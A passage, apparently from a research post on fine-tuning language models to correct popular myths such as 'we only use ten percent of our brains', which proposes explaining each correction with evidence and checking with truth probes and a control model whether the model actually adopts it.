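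The risk is probably lower for most popular myths. Models have usually learned the refutation as well as the myth, so the correction shouldn't look like a plain lie, and nobody writes correction data by telling a model to deceive. The risk would be highest for a myth that the model repeats however the question is worded and whose correction it has rarely seen. To test this, researchers could train a model on true corrections of such myths, with and without explanations, and compare its replies to unrelated questions.

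In the meantime, it makes sense to explain each correction. For example, a developer could add to the training sentence "We use all of our brains" that brain scans show activity throughout the brain, that damage to many different regions causes problems, and that the brain is unlikely to be mostly idle because it uses about a fifth of the body's energy. This gives the model a coherent account, like the one that did less harm in the experiment, and facts it can use in other answers.

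The developer should then check separately whether the model states the correction and whether it treats the correction as true. If it states the correction but still applies the myth in related tasks, or if a truth probe still classifies the myth as true, more training on the same sentence is unlikely to help. Training on more varied documents that include evidence is a better next step. For the unrelated questions, the developer should compare the model with a copy trained on the same number of true claims that the model already treated as true. Any rise beyond that copy's rate probably comes from the corrections.
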